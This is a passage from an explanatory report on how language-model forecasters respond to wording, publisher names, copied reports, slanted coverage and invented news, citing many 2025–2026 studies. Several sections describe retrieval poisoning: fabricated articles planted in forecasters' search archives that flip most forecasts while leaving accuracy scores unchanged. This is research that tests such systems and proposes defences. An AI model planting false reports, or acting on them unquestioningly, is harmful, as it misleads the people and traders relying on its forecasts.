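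Khaybullina kept each company's earnings the same and changed what analysts had expected, so that the company either beat the forecast or missed it. Khaybullina independently varied whether the commentary accompanying the announcement was upbeat or gloomy, using sentences such as "I feel optimistic about this announcement" or the same sentence with "pessimistic". The prompt stated that the commentary was opinion and added no facts. The test also varied whether the share price had recently risen or fallen, so that the effect of tone could also be compared with that of past prices.

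The models chose between two letters instead of stating a percentage, and Khaybullina calculated an estimate from the probability they assigned to each letter. The table shows how many points each change added to the estimate of a positive reaction, and how often the model could tell a beat from a miss when asked directly.

| Model | Beat instead of miss | Upbeat instead of gloomy | Recognised beat or miss |
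|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | −0.2 | 4.0 | 55% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | −0.1 | 0.2 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −0.2 | 30.4 | 64% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | −0.1 | 6.5 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion | 6.6 | 45.0 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion | 86.8 | 9.8 | 96% |

Tone had more effect than the earnings in five of the six models. Four of those five could barely distinguish an earnings beat from a miss, so they had little chance of using the figure properly. The fifth, Phi-3.5-mini, recognised the result 84% of the time, but the empty commentary still had nearly seven times as much influence as the earnings.

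The largest Qwen model relied mainly on the earnings. The empty opinions in the commentary had weakened the effect of the earnings, which rose to 97 points when the commentary was removed. The model may have responded to tone partly because it responded to any change in the text. An irrelevant detail about the colour of an office moved its estimate up or down by an average of 5.7 points, while tone, measured the same way, moved it by 10.9. For Phi-3.5-mini, the office detail moved the estimate by only 6 points, compared with 45 for tone.

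A model can follow the evidence and still give it the wrong weight. When earnings were only 2% above or below the forecast, changing a beat to a miss moved the largest Qwen model's answer by 80 points. That looks like a large overreaction, but the companies were fictional, so there were no later share prices to check it against. The results also depend on the exact model files. Two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave answers up to 52 points apart on the same prompt.

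*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, 2025) offers a way to judge how much wording should matter. The data came from 35,203 calls in which companies presented their annual results. Matera trained one statistical model to predict analysts' profit forecasts from the executives' speeches, and another to predict the companies' later profits. A language model then rewrote the speeches to sound, for example, more optimistic or more uncertain, without changing the figures. The change in each prediction measured the effect of the new wording.

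Both effects are measured in the same units as the forecast, profit as a share of the share price, so a researcher can compare them directly with the effect of real earnings news. More talk of uncertainty lowered the predicted analyst forecast by 9 cents per $100 of share price, but predicted profits by 41 cents. Analysts gave too little weight to this wording and, according to Matera, too much to optimism.

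Rewriting a speech can't change a company's profits, so the 41 cents reflects what has usually accompanied such language. The experiment also predicts the reactions of human analysts rather than those of a language model forecaster, but the same comparison would work for forecasters. In the invented example about the listing, rewording the weak fact persuasively added 9 points, about half as much as replacing it with the strong fact did.

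Nobody seems to have run the four-version test on open forecasting questions with a leading model of 2026. It would be inexpensive, since 50 questions, with four versions of an article for each and five runs per version, would take only 1,000 calls. Even if the model were as noisy as Lu and Zhang's, random variation between runs would add only about a third of a point to the standard error of the average wording effect. Differences between the questions would add more. The model couldn't know the answers to open questions from its training, and once the questions resolved, the tester could check whether the persuasive versions had made the forecasts less accurate.

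## Checking how the model treats sources and repeated reports

To check how a model treats sources, a tester can change only the publisher's name on an article, which should often affect the model's estimate. Forecasters also often receive several articles that tell the same story, so in a second check the tester adds copies of a report the model already has. These copies should hardly affect the estimate.

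### How far names and copies should move an estimate

In the earlier example, a newspaper's report that a company had hired banks had a likelihood ratio of 1.82 and raised the estimate of a filing from 20% to 31%. The same article should raise the estimate more if it came from a newspaper that prints fewer false stories, and not at all if it came from a website that is as likely to print such a story when it is false as when it is true. Nobody knows exactly how often real publishers get such stories wrong, but a tester can check that the estimate rises more for a reliable publisher than for an unreliable one.

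Now suppose that five newspapers carry the story and all of them copied it from one news agency. Once the agency has published the story, the newspapers will reprint it whether or not it is true. The five copies therefore have the same ratio as one report, and the estimate should stay at 31%. A model that took them for independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.82 five times:

0.25 × 1.82⁵ ≈ 5

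Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of 83%, so the model would overreact by 52 points.

Even if all five newspapers had investigated the story separately, 83% would be far too high. Their reports would make it almost certain that the company had hired banks, but the hiring has a ratio of only 3, so it could raise the estimate to 43% at most. To justify 83%, the reports would have to cover five different signs of a filing, none of which made the others more likely.

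| What the model reads | Correct estimate |
|---|---|
| One report that the company has hired banks | 31% |
| The same report in five newspapers | 31% |
| Reports from five newspapers that each investigated the hiring | 43% |
| Reports of five unrelated signs, each with a ratio of 1.82 | 83% |

Many reports are only partly independent. Two reporters who interview the same official will both repeat that official's mistakes, but each can also add their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports should count when each is right 65% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.86. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three if their errors are unrelated, and should raise an estimate of 20% to 62%. They count as 1.70 reports if the errors have a correlation of 0.3 (raising the estimate to 42%), as 1.27 if the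 correlation is 0.6 (35%), and as one if the reports are copies (32%).

Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy in another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the archive and the search program could not recognise reworded copies. The team sorted 150 of the matched pairs with the help of an AI assistant. The text came from a news agency in 52 pairs, the two outlets had the same owner in 40, and one outlet had licensed the text in 22. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages, but removing such text from the whole sample did not change the 18.9% figure.

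### Changing the publisher's name

Lu and Zhang tried the publisher check on 500 resolved forecasting questions from ForecastBench. They built forecasters from small open models and let them search 17.4 million news articles collected before each forecast date. They then added five invented articles per question, all supporting a yes answer, and varied only the publisher's name. The average estimate rose by 0.215 when the articles carried the names of major wire services, by 0.212 with obscure websites, and by 0.214 with the outlets that appeared most often in the archive.

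If a model appears to ignore sources, the fault may lie in the program around it. In the published prompts, a model first reduces each article to bullet points without being told to keep the publisher's name, so the name may never reach the forecasting step. A tester should therefore read the final prompt before concluding that the forecasting model ignores sources. The result is just as bad for the user either way, since a forecaster can't discount an unreliable publisher without knowing who published the article.

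In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that a named news site had given a certain figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. The 132 sites varied separately in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers measured by combining published ratings. Over about 670,000 trials, the size of the revision had a correlation of 0.07 with a site's popularity and only 0.03 with its reliability.

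Both correlations are probably too low, because the answers were on different scales. A revision of 10 could be large for one question and trivial for another. But even when the researchers compared revisions on the same question with the same size of error, the models revised more for the more reliable site in only 51% or 52% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site first, the models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ratings. The size of the models' revisions then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so the revisions only partly reflected how the models had rated the source.

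Models do respond to larger differences between sources. Jhang found that most of them discount what "someone said". In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables that disagreed about an invented person, organisation or other subject. They measured how crediting the tables to different invented sources changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, usually with government first. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the finding about popular sites.

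A fixed ranking of this kind is a poor guide for a forecaster. For example, a newspaper may well be more reliable than a ministry about whether the ministry will miss its own deadline. A tester should therefore choose questions where it is clear which publisher deserves more trust, and include some where the less famous publisher deserves it, as when a local newspaper reports on a local court.

A source's description can also affect a model when it should not. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), the prompt stated that every source was 80% reliable, so describing a source's race added no information about its reliability. A model configuration called Luna High still disregarded 46% of reports from sources described as Black, compared with 9% from sources described as white. Another model, Haiku, disregarded about three-quarters of the reports from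 any source whose race was described.

### Adding copies of one report

Repetition can reverse a model's preference for one source over another. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media users, the source the models had trusted least. All 13 models preferred the users' version, and repeating it shifted their preference toward it by an average of 34 percentage points.

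The researchers then varied the number of users and the number of tables separately. When they credited both copies of the table to the same user, the preference still moved by 30 points, although no one new had backed the claim. When they named two users above a single table, it moved by only 6 points, and the models still favored the government's version. The shift therefore came mainly from repeating the text, when only the second user should have mattered. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so they had no chance to identify the duplication and correct for it.

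Metales and colleagues tested how models handle repeated reports, using 80 false claims about invented people. A model read one or more reports of a claim, each from a different invented outlet, and was asked whether it was true. Some prompts added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three differently worded reports |
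|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4, 14 billion | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted almost none of the claims without a report, and they accepted true and false claims about invented people at similar rates, so they were relying on the reports alone. The copies clearly raised acceptance for Llama 3.2 and phi4. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had already accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could add little.

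Acceptance depended on the outlets' names as well as the repeated text. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. When three identical reports carried the well-known names Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because identical text from three rivals looks suspicious. Llama 3.2 and phi4 also accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so a tester who tries only one number of copies could easily misjudge the effect.

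Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when it read the note. Three reprints of one story provide as much evidence as one report, but the model accepted 64% of the claims after one report and none after three reprints with the note. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. A forecaster that behaved this way would ignore genuine news whenever several newspapers carried the same agency report.

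Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, compared with 76% when the wording was identical. This could be a problem for systems that summarise each article separately, as Halawi and colleagues' system does. The summaries of five identical reports may all differ slightly, and the forecasting model would then lose the clearest sign that the reports were copies. To check for this, a tester has to run the copies through the whole program, not just paste them into the last prompt.

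Different documents can share an origin too. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models give too much credit to separate medical publications that come from the same clinical trial. It also cites the GroupQA test, in which reworded repetition could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents did.

### More articles and higher estimates

A forecaster can make a similar mistake with articles that are not copies by treating the amount of coverage as a sign that the event will happen. The average estimate from Lu and Zhang's small models rose from 0.20 with no articles to 0.46 with three to five, though only 15% of the questions resolved yes.

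Part of that rise may be reasonable, because journalists write more about events that are likely to happen. But the estimates also rose when the questions stayed the same. One forecaster, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave an average estimate of 0.33 on the 500 questions without news search and 0.49 with it. Lu and Zhang also wrote articles that favoured neither answer, and adding five of these per question raised the average estimate by another 3 to 7 points, depending on the forecaster.

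Reading the news worsened the Qwen forecaster's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250, which is what it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. With the news, the forecaster's estimates were much too high overall, although the news contained some useful information and made it slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If we pick one event that happened and one that did not, it gave the higher estimate to the event that happened about 72% of the time with news and 71% without.

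The effect of news varies between systems. It improved the GPT-4 forecasts of Halawi and colleagues, but the small models in EvolveCast mostly got no closer to the crowd's forecasts when they saw all the earlier headlines.

Lu and Zhang also varied how many invented articles they planted in the Qwen forecaster's archive. They measured how many of the forecasts that started below 50% rose above it after the forecaster searched an archive containing articles that supported yes. With one planted article per question, 56% did, and with ten, 89% did. Some would have crossed anyway, since 12% of forecasts crossed 50% in one direction or the other when nothing changed, and 30% rose above it with five balanced articles.

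The average estimate started at 49% and rose by 13 points with one planted article and by 27 points with ten. Those rises correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.7 and 3.3, so ten articles had roughly the effect of two independent ones. The forecaster was therefore not multiplying the odds again for every article, as in the 83% example. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, likewise found in other tasks that successive pieces of evidence moved models by less than the sum of their separate effects. The greater problem with Lu and Zhang's forecaster was how much the first article moved its estimate.

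### Whether stronger models do better

Nobody seems to have published results from either check using forecasting questions and a leading model of late 2026, so the evidence comes from simpler tasks. The results depend heavily on the task.

In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, larger and newer models were better at judging claims but no better at judging sources. GPT-5 did best of the 13 models on claims, revising more when a claim brought it closer to the truth in 55% of comparisons. Like most of the others, it revised more for the more reliable site in only 51%. Forecasters depend more on judging sources because they can't check claims about the future against stored knowledge.

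Reasoning may help a model judge sources more than size does. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models that reason before answering were better at separating reliable from unreliable sources, and the best was o3-mini, which is probably smaller than GPT-4o. The models generally did worse on real news articles than on invented examples. The real articles were more alike in style, so the models may have been judging sources partly by how they were written.

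In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested newer models on invented scenarios with conflicting reports. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped these track records and measured how many of the models' choices changed. In other scenarios, they first repeated a report, then had a second messenger pass on the same original record, and finally gave the second messenger a separate record. The table shows how much the models' choices changed at each step, in percentage points.

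| Model | Swapping the track records | Repeating a report | Adding a second messenger | Giving that messenger a separate record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 0 | −7 | 8 | 20 |

All five models responded more to a separate record than to repetition or a second messenger, a much better result than the older models achieved. Repetition alone still moved Claude Opus 4.7's forecasts toward a report, but it moved GPT-6 Sol's forecasts away from it.

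The track records affected some models' choices much more than others'. All five models could identify the source with the better record at least 98% of the time when asked directly, but the records had almost no effect on which source GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8 chose. The choices don't show how much weight a model gave the records, because a model with only a slight preference for the better source could still choose it every time. GPT-6 Sol's score of 100 therefore doesn't prove that its probabilities would move by the right amount.

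*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found the same gap between recognising a flaw and using that knowledge. All six models criticised a claim with impossible statistics when they saw it alone. When one of four sources made the same claim, the impossible statistics increased that source's influence almost as much as valid ones did.

Shao and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They told four recent models how reliable each report was, which reports shared a source and how strongly the errors were related, and asked for probabilities. At the two intermediate levels of dependence, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports the weight of 1.70 and 1.27 independent reports, almost exactly the correct values. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning turned off, gave three copies the weight of 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, gave three agreeing reports less weight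 than a single report at the intermediate levels.

The two strongest models can do the calculation, but these were textbook problems with every number supplied, so the results don't show whether the models would recognise a copied story in the news. Newspapers often remove the agency's credit and cut the last paragraphs when they reprint a story, so a forecaster would have to work out that the reports had a common origin before it could count them correctly.

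## Testing with slanted and invented news

The tests so far changed one feature of an article at a time. In ordinary use, a forecaster reads whatever its search returns, which may include speculation, one-sided coverage and false stories. Researchers have tested forecasters on such news too, but it is harder to tell from the results whether a model made a mistake or had bad luck.

### Genuine news that led to wrong answers

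In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer 150 forecasting questions with and without news. For each question, the news was up to ten excerpts from before the question opened. On average, the models answered 64% of the questions correctly without news and 62% with it, but the effect of news varied by subject.

| Subject | Right without news | Right with news |
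|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Each subject had only 25 questions, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The published Brier scores don't help, because some are impossible. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score is 0.40. A right answer means the estimate was on the correct side of 50%, so its squared error is at most 0.25. Even if every wrong answer had been completely confident, the score could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The researchers may have treated a model's confidence in "no" as its probability of "yes".

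Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one, with an example of each. They call the first rumour overweighting. Their example is a question from 11 April 2025 about whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. According to the main text, the model switched from no to yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. In the transcript, however, the model answered no both times, and its estimate rose from 12% to 42%.

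That revision implies a likelihood ratio of about 5, which is defensible. The news indicated that tariffs might already be as high as 145%, a possibility missing from the model's first answer, so a small further rise would have been enough. Fortune (2025) confirms the 145% figure. The United States cut the rate to 30% in May, but a forecaster could not have known that in April.

The example of recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest news, is also doubtful. The question, dated 11 June 2025, was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. The model gave 34% without news and 54% after reading that the index had returned to about 6,000. Without news, it did not know the index's level, so it considered several possibilities and estimated a 50% to 65% chance if the index was already at 6,000 or more. The 54% estimate was therefore close to what its earlier reasoning implied.

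The index then lost 68.29 points on 13 June, after Israel attacked Iran, and closed at 5,976.97, according to CP24's *Oil prices leap 7% and US stocks slump more than 1%* (2025). It had closed the day before at about 6,045, five points below the threshold. An estimate of 54% looks reasonable for an event that came so close to happening.

The third example is a real error, which Karkar and Chopra call definition drift. The question was whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications in March, and gave a probability of 58%. The search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which seemed relevant only because it has the same initials, and the model lowered its estimate to 35%. The dates of a trucking show have a likelihood ratio of 1 for this question.

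### Coverage of the war in Ukraine

In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) looked for a consistent slant rather than single mistakes. They used 111 Polymarket markets about the war in Ukraine, 65 on whether one side would control a place by a certain date and 46 on diplomacy. Four models made about 93,000 predictions of the market prices, from six hours to seven days ahead.

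The team gave the models information in steps. The first version included only a description of the market and its recent prices. Other versions added a price chart or English-language news. A fuller version combined the chart and the news with a war map and traders' comments, and the last added Ukrainian military sources.

Three of the models had no knowledge of the outcomes. With the basic information, their predictions of territorial market prices a week ahead leaned towards Russian capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with the actual prices. With all the English-language material, the lean grew to 3.4 points. The increase was 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the last could be chance (p = 0.066).

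Market overpricing may explain the original 2.0 points. Polymarket's prices overestimated the chance of Russian capture by 3.5 points compared with the outcomes. Overpriced markets tend to fall as they approach resolution, so a model that repeated today's price would also be too high compared with the price a week later. Overpricing can't explain the additional 1.4 points, because the models had the same prices in both conditions. But it means the models' total error was probably larger than 3.4 points when measured against outcomes instead of prices.

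When the English-language material pushed a prediction towards capture, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. Khandoga and colleagues compared these figures with 50%, as if random pushes would be wrong half the time. But only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved yes, so prices probably fell much more often than they rose. Random pushes towards capture would then also have been wrong more than half the time.

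The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was trained on data from after the events and could recall many of the outcomes. Its pushes towards capture were wrong 72% of the time as well, and the team concludes that the bias comes from the news and not from missing information about the outcomes. That may be true, but the error rates would also be similar if they mainly reflected how rarely the prices rose. Comparing the models' pushes with random upward pushes in the same markets on the same dates would be a better test.

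The table shows how much larger or smaller each model's average error was than the error from predicting no change in price.

| Model | Basic information | With English news | With all English material | With Ukrainian sources too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3% | −1.6% | +1.0% | −1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.5% | +5.9% | +15.5% | +12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | +12.9% | +16.9% | +19.4% | +15.5% |

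All three models did worse with the news and worse again with the rest of the material, but none of the increases in error from the full English material was significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. The news accounted for only part of each increase, so it does not explain the whole lean towards capture. The traders' comments may have contributed too.

The English-language material did no such harm to predictions about diplomacy, and slightly improved those of Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.03). The problem was therefore specific to questions about territory. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the average lean on those questions only slightly, from 3.4 points to 3.2. These sources represent one side in the war, so the improvement may have come from one slant partly cancelling another.

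The team suspects that the lean came from the wording of the coverage. In the models' reasoning, "advance into" appeared 77 times near a mention of Russia and never near a mention of Ukraine. But many of the questions were about places that Russia was trying to take, so a neutral account would also have used the phrase mostly for Russia. The selection of stories could matter as much as their wording. If reporters write about an assault when it begins but not when it fails, the forecaster will expect too many captures even if every article is accurate. Rewriting the same articles with neutral verbs would show how much of the lean came from the wording.

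Even the outcomes of these markets are not completely reliable. Polymarket settles many of them using maps from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. In November 2025, someone edited ISW's map to show a false Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad just as a bet on it was resolving, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. ISW (2025) confirmed that the edit was unauthorised and said it had removed the change. When only three markets in a sample resolve yes, one false resolution would make a large difference to the results.

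### Invented articles

Zhang and Stadie gave models invented news for 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction market questions about sports, politics and the economy. Each question had one invented article that supported a direction fixed in advance. One article reported a surprise government fine of $2.5 billion for Disney. After receiving it, a forecasting system changed its five-day forecast for Disney's shares from a 1.4% rise to a 2.4% fall.

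After reading an article that contradicted their forecasts, the models switched to the article's side in 82% of forecasts about shares and 74% of those about prediction markets. When asked again with no new information, they had reversed only 17% and 5%, respectively. The models included GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the problem is not limited to small models like those Lu and Zhang tested.

Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two systems from near the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, using their published descriptions. Both combine several forecasts, each based on its own searches. The table shows the share of opposed forecasts that switched sides when the systems read an invented article.

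| System | Shares | Sports | Politics | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search and one forecast | 80% | 51% | 88% | 83% |
| AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | 54% | 31% | 63% | 62% |
| Grok system, rebuilt | 93% | 33% | 77% | 69% |

The difference between the two rebuilt systems on shares came mostly from their language models. When the AIA Forecaster used Grok 4.20, the Grok system's model, 96% of its opposed forecasts switched. When the Grok system used the three models that the AIA Forecaster normally used in these tests, its figure fell to 60%. Combining forecasts helped with those models mainly because each one drew on more reading, so the invented article was one passage in about 22 instead of one in five.

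When the rebuilt systems ran their own searches on the share questions, they found the invented article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a single search. However, they searched archives of a few thousand passages, while the real systems search the open web. The result shows a weakness in the published designs, but not how often the companies' own products would find such an article.

An invented article changed 64% of decisions about shares (up, down or too small a move to act on) and 52% of decisions about prediction markets. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% and 17%, respectively. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the false claim caused most of the effect, because adding any extra document would account for only about a third of it.

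The comparison rules out the extra document as the main cause. But the system's search had passed over the genuine articles, and nobody had chosen them for being decisive, whereas the invented ones described events that bore directly on the question. Models should respond more to a decisive report than to a routine one, so a tester would need equally decisive genuine reports to find out whether models respond too much to false ones.

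### Whether the models should have believed the reports

A reader who can't check a report should still usually change their estimate in response to it, since most reports of important events are true. As with the newspaper story about the banks, the right estimate is an average of what the reader would estimate if the report were true and if it were false, weighted by the chance of each. We call the chance that the report is invented q.

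Suppose a newspaper reports that the same company's board has voted to file this month. The report would raise the estimate from 20% to 95% if true and leave it at 20% if invented. The right estimate depends on q as follows.

| Chance that the report is invented | Correct estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 5% | 91% |
| 33% | 70% |
| 60% | 50% |

A careful reader should therefore cross 50% unless the report is at least 60% likely to be false. A credulous reader would cross it too, so telling them apart requires measuring how far the estimate moves, not just counting reversals. If a third of such reports are invented, the careful reader moves to 70% and the credulous one to 95%.

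Models that followed the invented articles could have been responding to evidence rather than rhetoric. A report of a board vote is evidence to someone who doesn't know it is false, because such reports appear more often when a filing is coming. In one of Zhang and Stadie's comparisons, wording did have a measurable effect: articles about shares changed decisions 7.3 percentage points more often when they stated their conclusion outright. That effect is small compared with the effect of the claimed events, and part of it may have come from models that had missed what the events implied.

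The stronger criticism is that the models seem to have given no weight to the chance that the reports were false. The invented event was the main stated reason in 95% of the forecasts based on a single search. Depending on the system, the models expressed doubt about the event in only 4% to 6% of their explanations, even though the prompt had warned that the evidence might be unreliable and told them to weigh it critically. The prompt also limited the explanation to two or three sentences, so the models may have left out some doubts.

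Zhang and Stadie tested whether the models could recognise false reports by showing them one passage at a time and asking whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. If one article in a hundred were invented, a flagged article would still have only about a 2% chance of being invented.

The models did have some useful information about which reports were false. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They may have been choosing the most surprising story, which would be a sensible strategy. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much more suspicious one passage seems than another, so asking for the probability that each report is false might produce a figure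 that a forecaster could use as q.

The value of q should depend on the event as well as the publisher. Suppose genuine reports of a board vote appear for 1% of companies like this one, and invented reports for 0.1%. About 9% of all such reports are then invented. For a surprise fine of billions of dollars, genuine reports might be as rare as invented ones, so half of all such reports would be invented. A forecaster should therefore be more doubtful of more surprising news, unless a report from that source is very unlikely to be invented.

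A lack of other coverage should also count against a report. If a well-known company decided to list its shares, other newspapers would soon repeat the news. Suppose a forecaster initially gives the report a 10% chance of being invented, then searches the next day and finds no other coverage. If that would happen for 5% of true reports and 90% of invented ones, the likelihood ratio in favour of invention is 18, so the chance that the report is invented rises to 67%. The estimate of a filing should then be only 45%. Missing coverage would mean much less in the first few minutes, because true stories also start with one outlet.

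In the rebuilt AIA Forecaster, a supervising model reviews the separate forecasts and can run more searches. In 29% of the runs with an invented article, it flagged that the event had only one source or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the average forecast only when its confidence was high, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports a similar result in other tasks, where models detected contradictory evidence but failed to handle it safely.

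A tester could measure how much a model discounts a report for possible invention by showing it the board report in separate calls. One version would add that the company had confirmed the vote, and another would add that a third of such reports were invented. In the example, the right answers are 95% and 70%. A model that gave 95% both times would be failing to account for the stated chance of invention. A third version, with neither note, would show how much the model discounts such reports without being prompted.

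### Two reports that point in opposite directions

Zhang and Stadie expected models to become less certain after reading two invented articles that supported opposite directions. On 41 questions about shares, 68% of forecasts were too small to act on without invented news, compared with 30% with one invented article and 31% with two opposed articles. The typical forecast was nearly twice as large with both articles as with neither.

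The models' explanations mentioned the disagreement 83% of the time, but none of the 614 hedged about the direction. Some of this confidence could be reasonable, since a large contract and a lawsuit can both be real without cancelling each other out. The prompt also required a single figure, so the models could not report a wider range of possible outcomes.

The order of the articles should not have mattered. For the chipmaker Texas Instruments, one invented article reported a supply agreement with Apple and the other a government lawsuit over price-fixing. A model predicted a 4.0% rise in the share price when the agreement came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit did. This was an extreme case. On average, putting an article first raised the chance that the prediction followed it by only about 9 percentage points. Reversing the order is still an easy way to test any forecaster, since the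 two predictions should match whatever the right answer is.

### Why average accuracy hid the effect

Zhang and Stadie compared the share forecasts with later prices. The forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without the invented articles and 52% with them, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and Stadie saw the effect only when they separated the questions by whether the article had pointed in the right direction.

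| Questions | Right without the article | Right with the article |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| 87 where the article's direction was wrong | 50% | 15% |
| 96 where it was right | 46% | 86% |

The forecasts now mostly followed the article's direction. That direction was right about half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out and the accuracy figures looked normal. But anyone trading on the forecasts would have been making the bets that the article's writer wanted. Similarly, in *TradeTrap* (2025), one trading program's returns stayed stable even though false news was still driving its decisions.

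The cancellation was so complete partly because the models had no skill at predicting share prices to begin with. A forecaster that was right 80% of the time would drop to about 50% if it followed invented articles on every question, and its users would soon notice. But articles planted on 10 of 300 questions would lower its accuracy by only one point. The same problem arises with the milder slant in the Ukraine study, where the models' consistent lean accounted for only 2% to 9% of their squared error, so an accuracy score would hardly have revealed it.

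A false report can even make a forecaster look good. On the morning of 7 April 2025, an anonymous account on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. The S&P 500 rose by more than 7% before the White House denied the story about an hour later, according to *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025). Hassett had said only that the president would decide.

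Traders had seconds to react and little chance to check the story, so they behaved much like the models. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause that excluded China, according to an editor's note in Czopek (2025), *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*. A forecaster that raised its estimate on Monday because of the false story, and kept it high because it missed the denial, would have scored very well on Wednesday.

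## Ways to make estimates follow the evidence

The simplest way to protect a forecaster from persuasive wording is to shrink all its revisions, but this weakens its response to facts just as much. In the invented example of the four-version test, a stronger fact added 17 points to the estimate and persuasive wording added 7. Halving every revision would reduce these to 8.5 and 3.5, so wording would still have about two-fifths as much effect as the facts. A good remedy should reduce the effect of wording, copies or false reports more than the effect of evidence. Few studies have measured both effects, and most report only accuracy or only resistance to bad information.

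### Instructions

Lu and Zhang stressed base rates in the prompt for one version of their small Qwen forecaster and instructed it to discount speculative coverage. They wanted to correct its tendency to give higher estimates when it read more articles. The average estimate fell from 49% to 39% on questions where 15% of the events happened, and the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184.

The prompt is easy to add, but it may not be the only cause of the improvement. The same version also filtered articles more strictly and kept at most five, while the original kept up to ten. Fewer articles would probably have lowered the estimates even without the prompt. The same model still did better with no news, scoring 0.159.

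The stricter version was also easier to mislead. When Lu and Zhang planted five invented articles per question, its average estimate rose by 29 points, compared with 21.5 for the original. The relevance filter is probably the cause. On a scale from 1 to 6, the model rated the planted articles 5.8 for relevance on average and genuine articles only 3.4, so a higher threshold removed mostly genuine news. Planted articles filled an average of 3.7 of the five places, compared with 4.1 of ten in the original.

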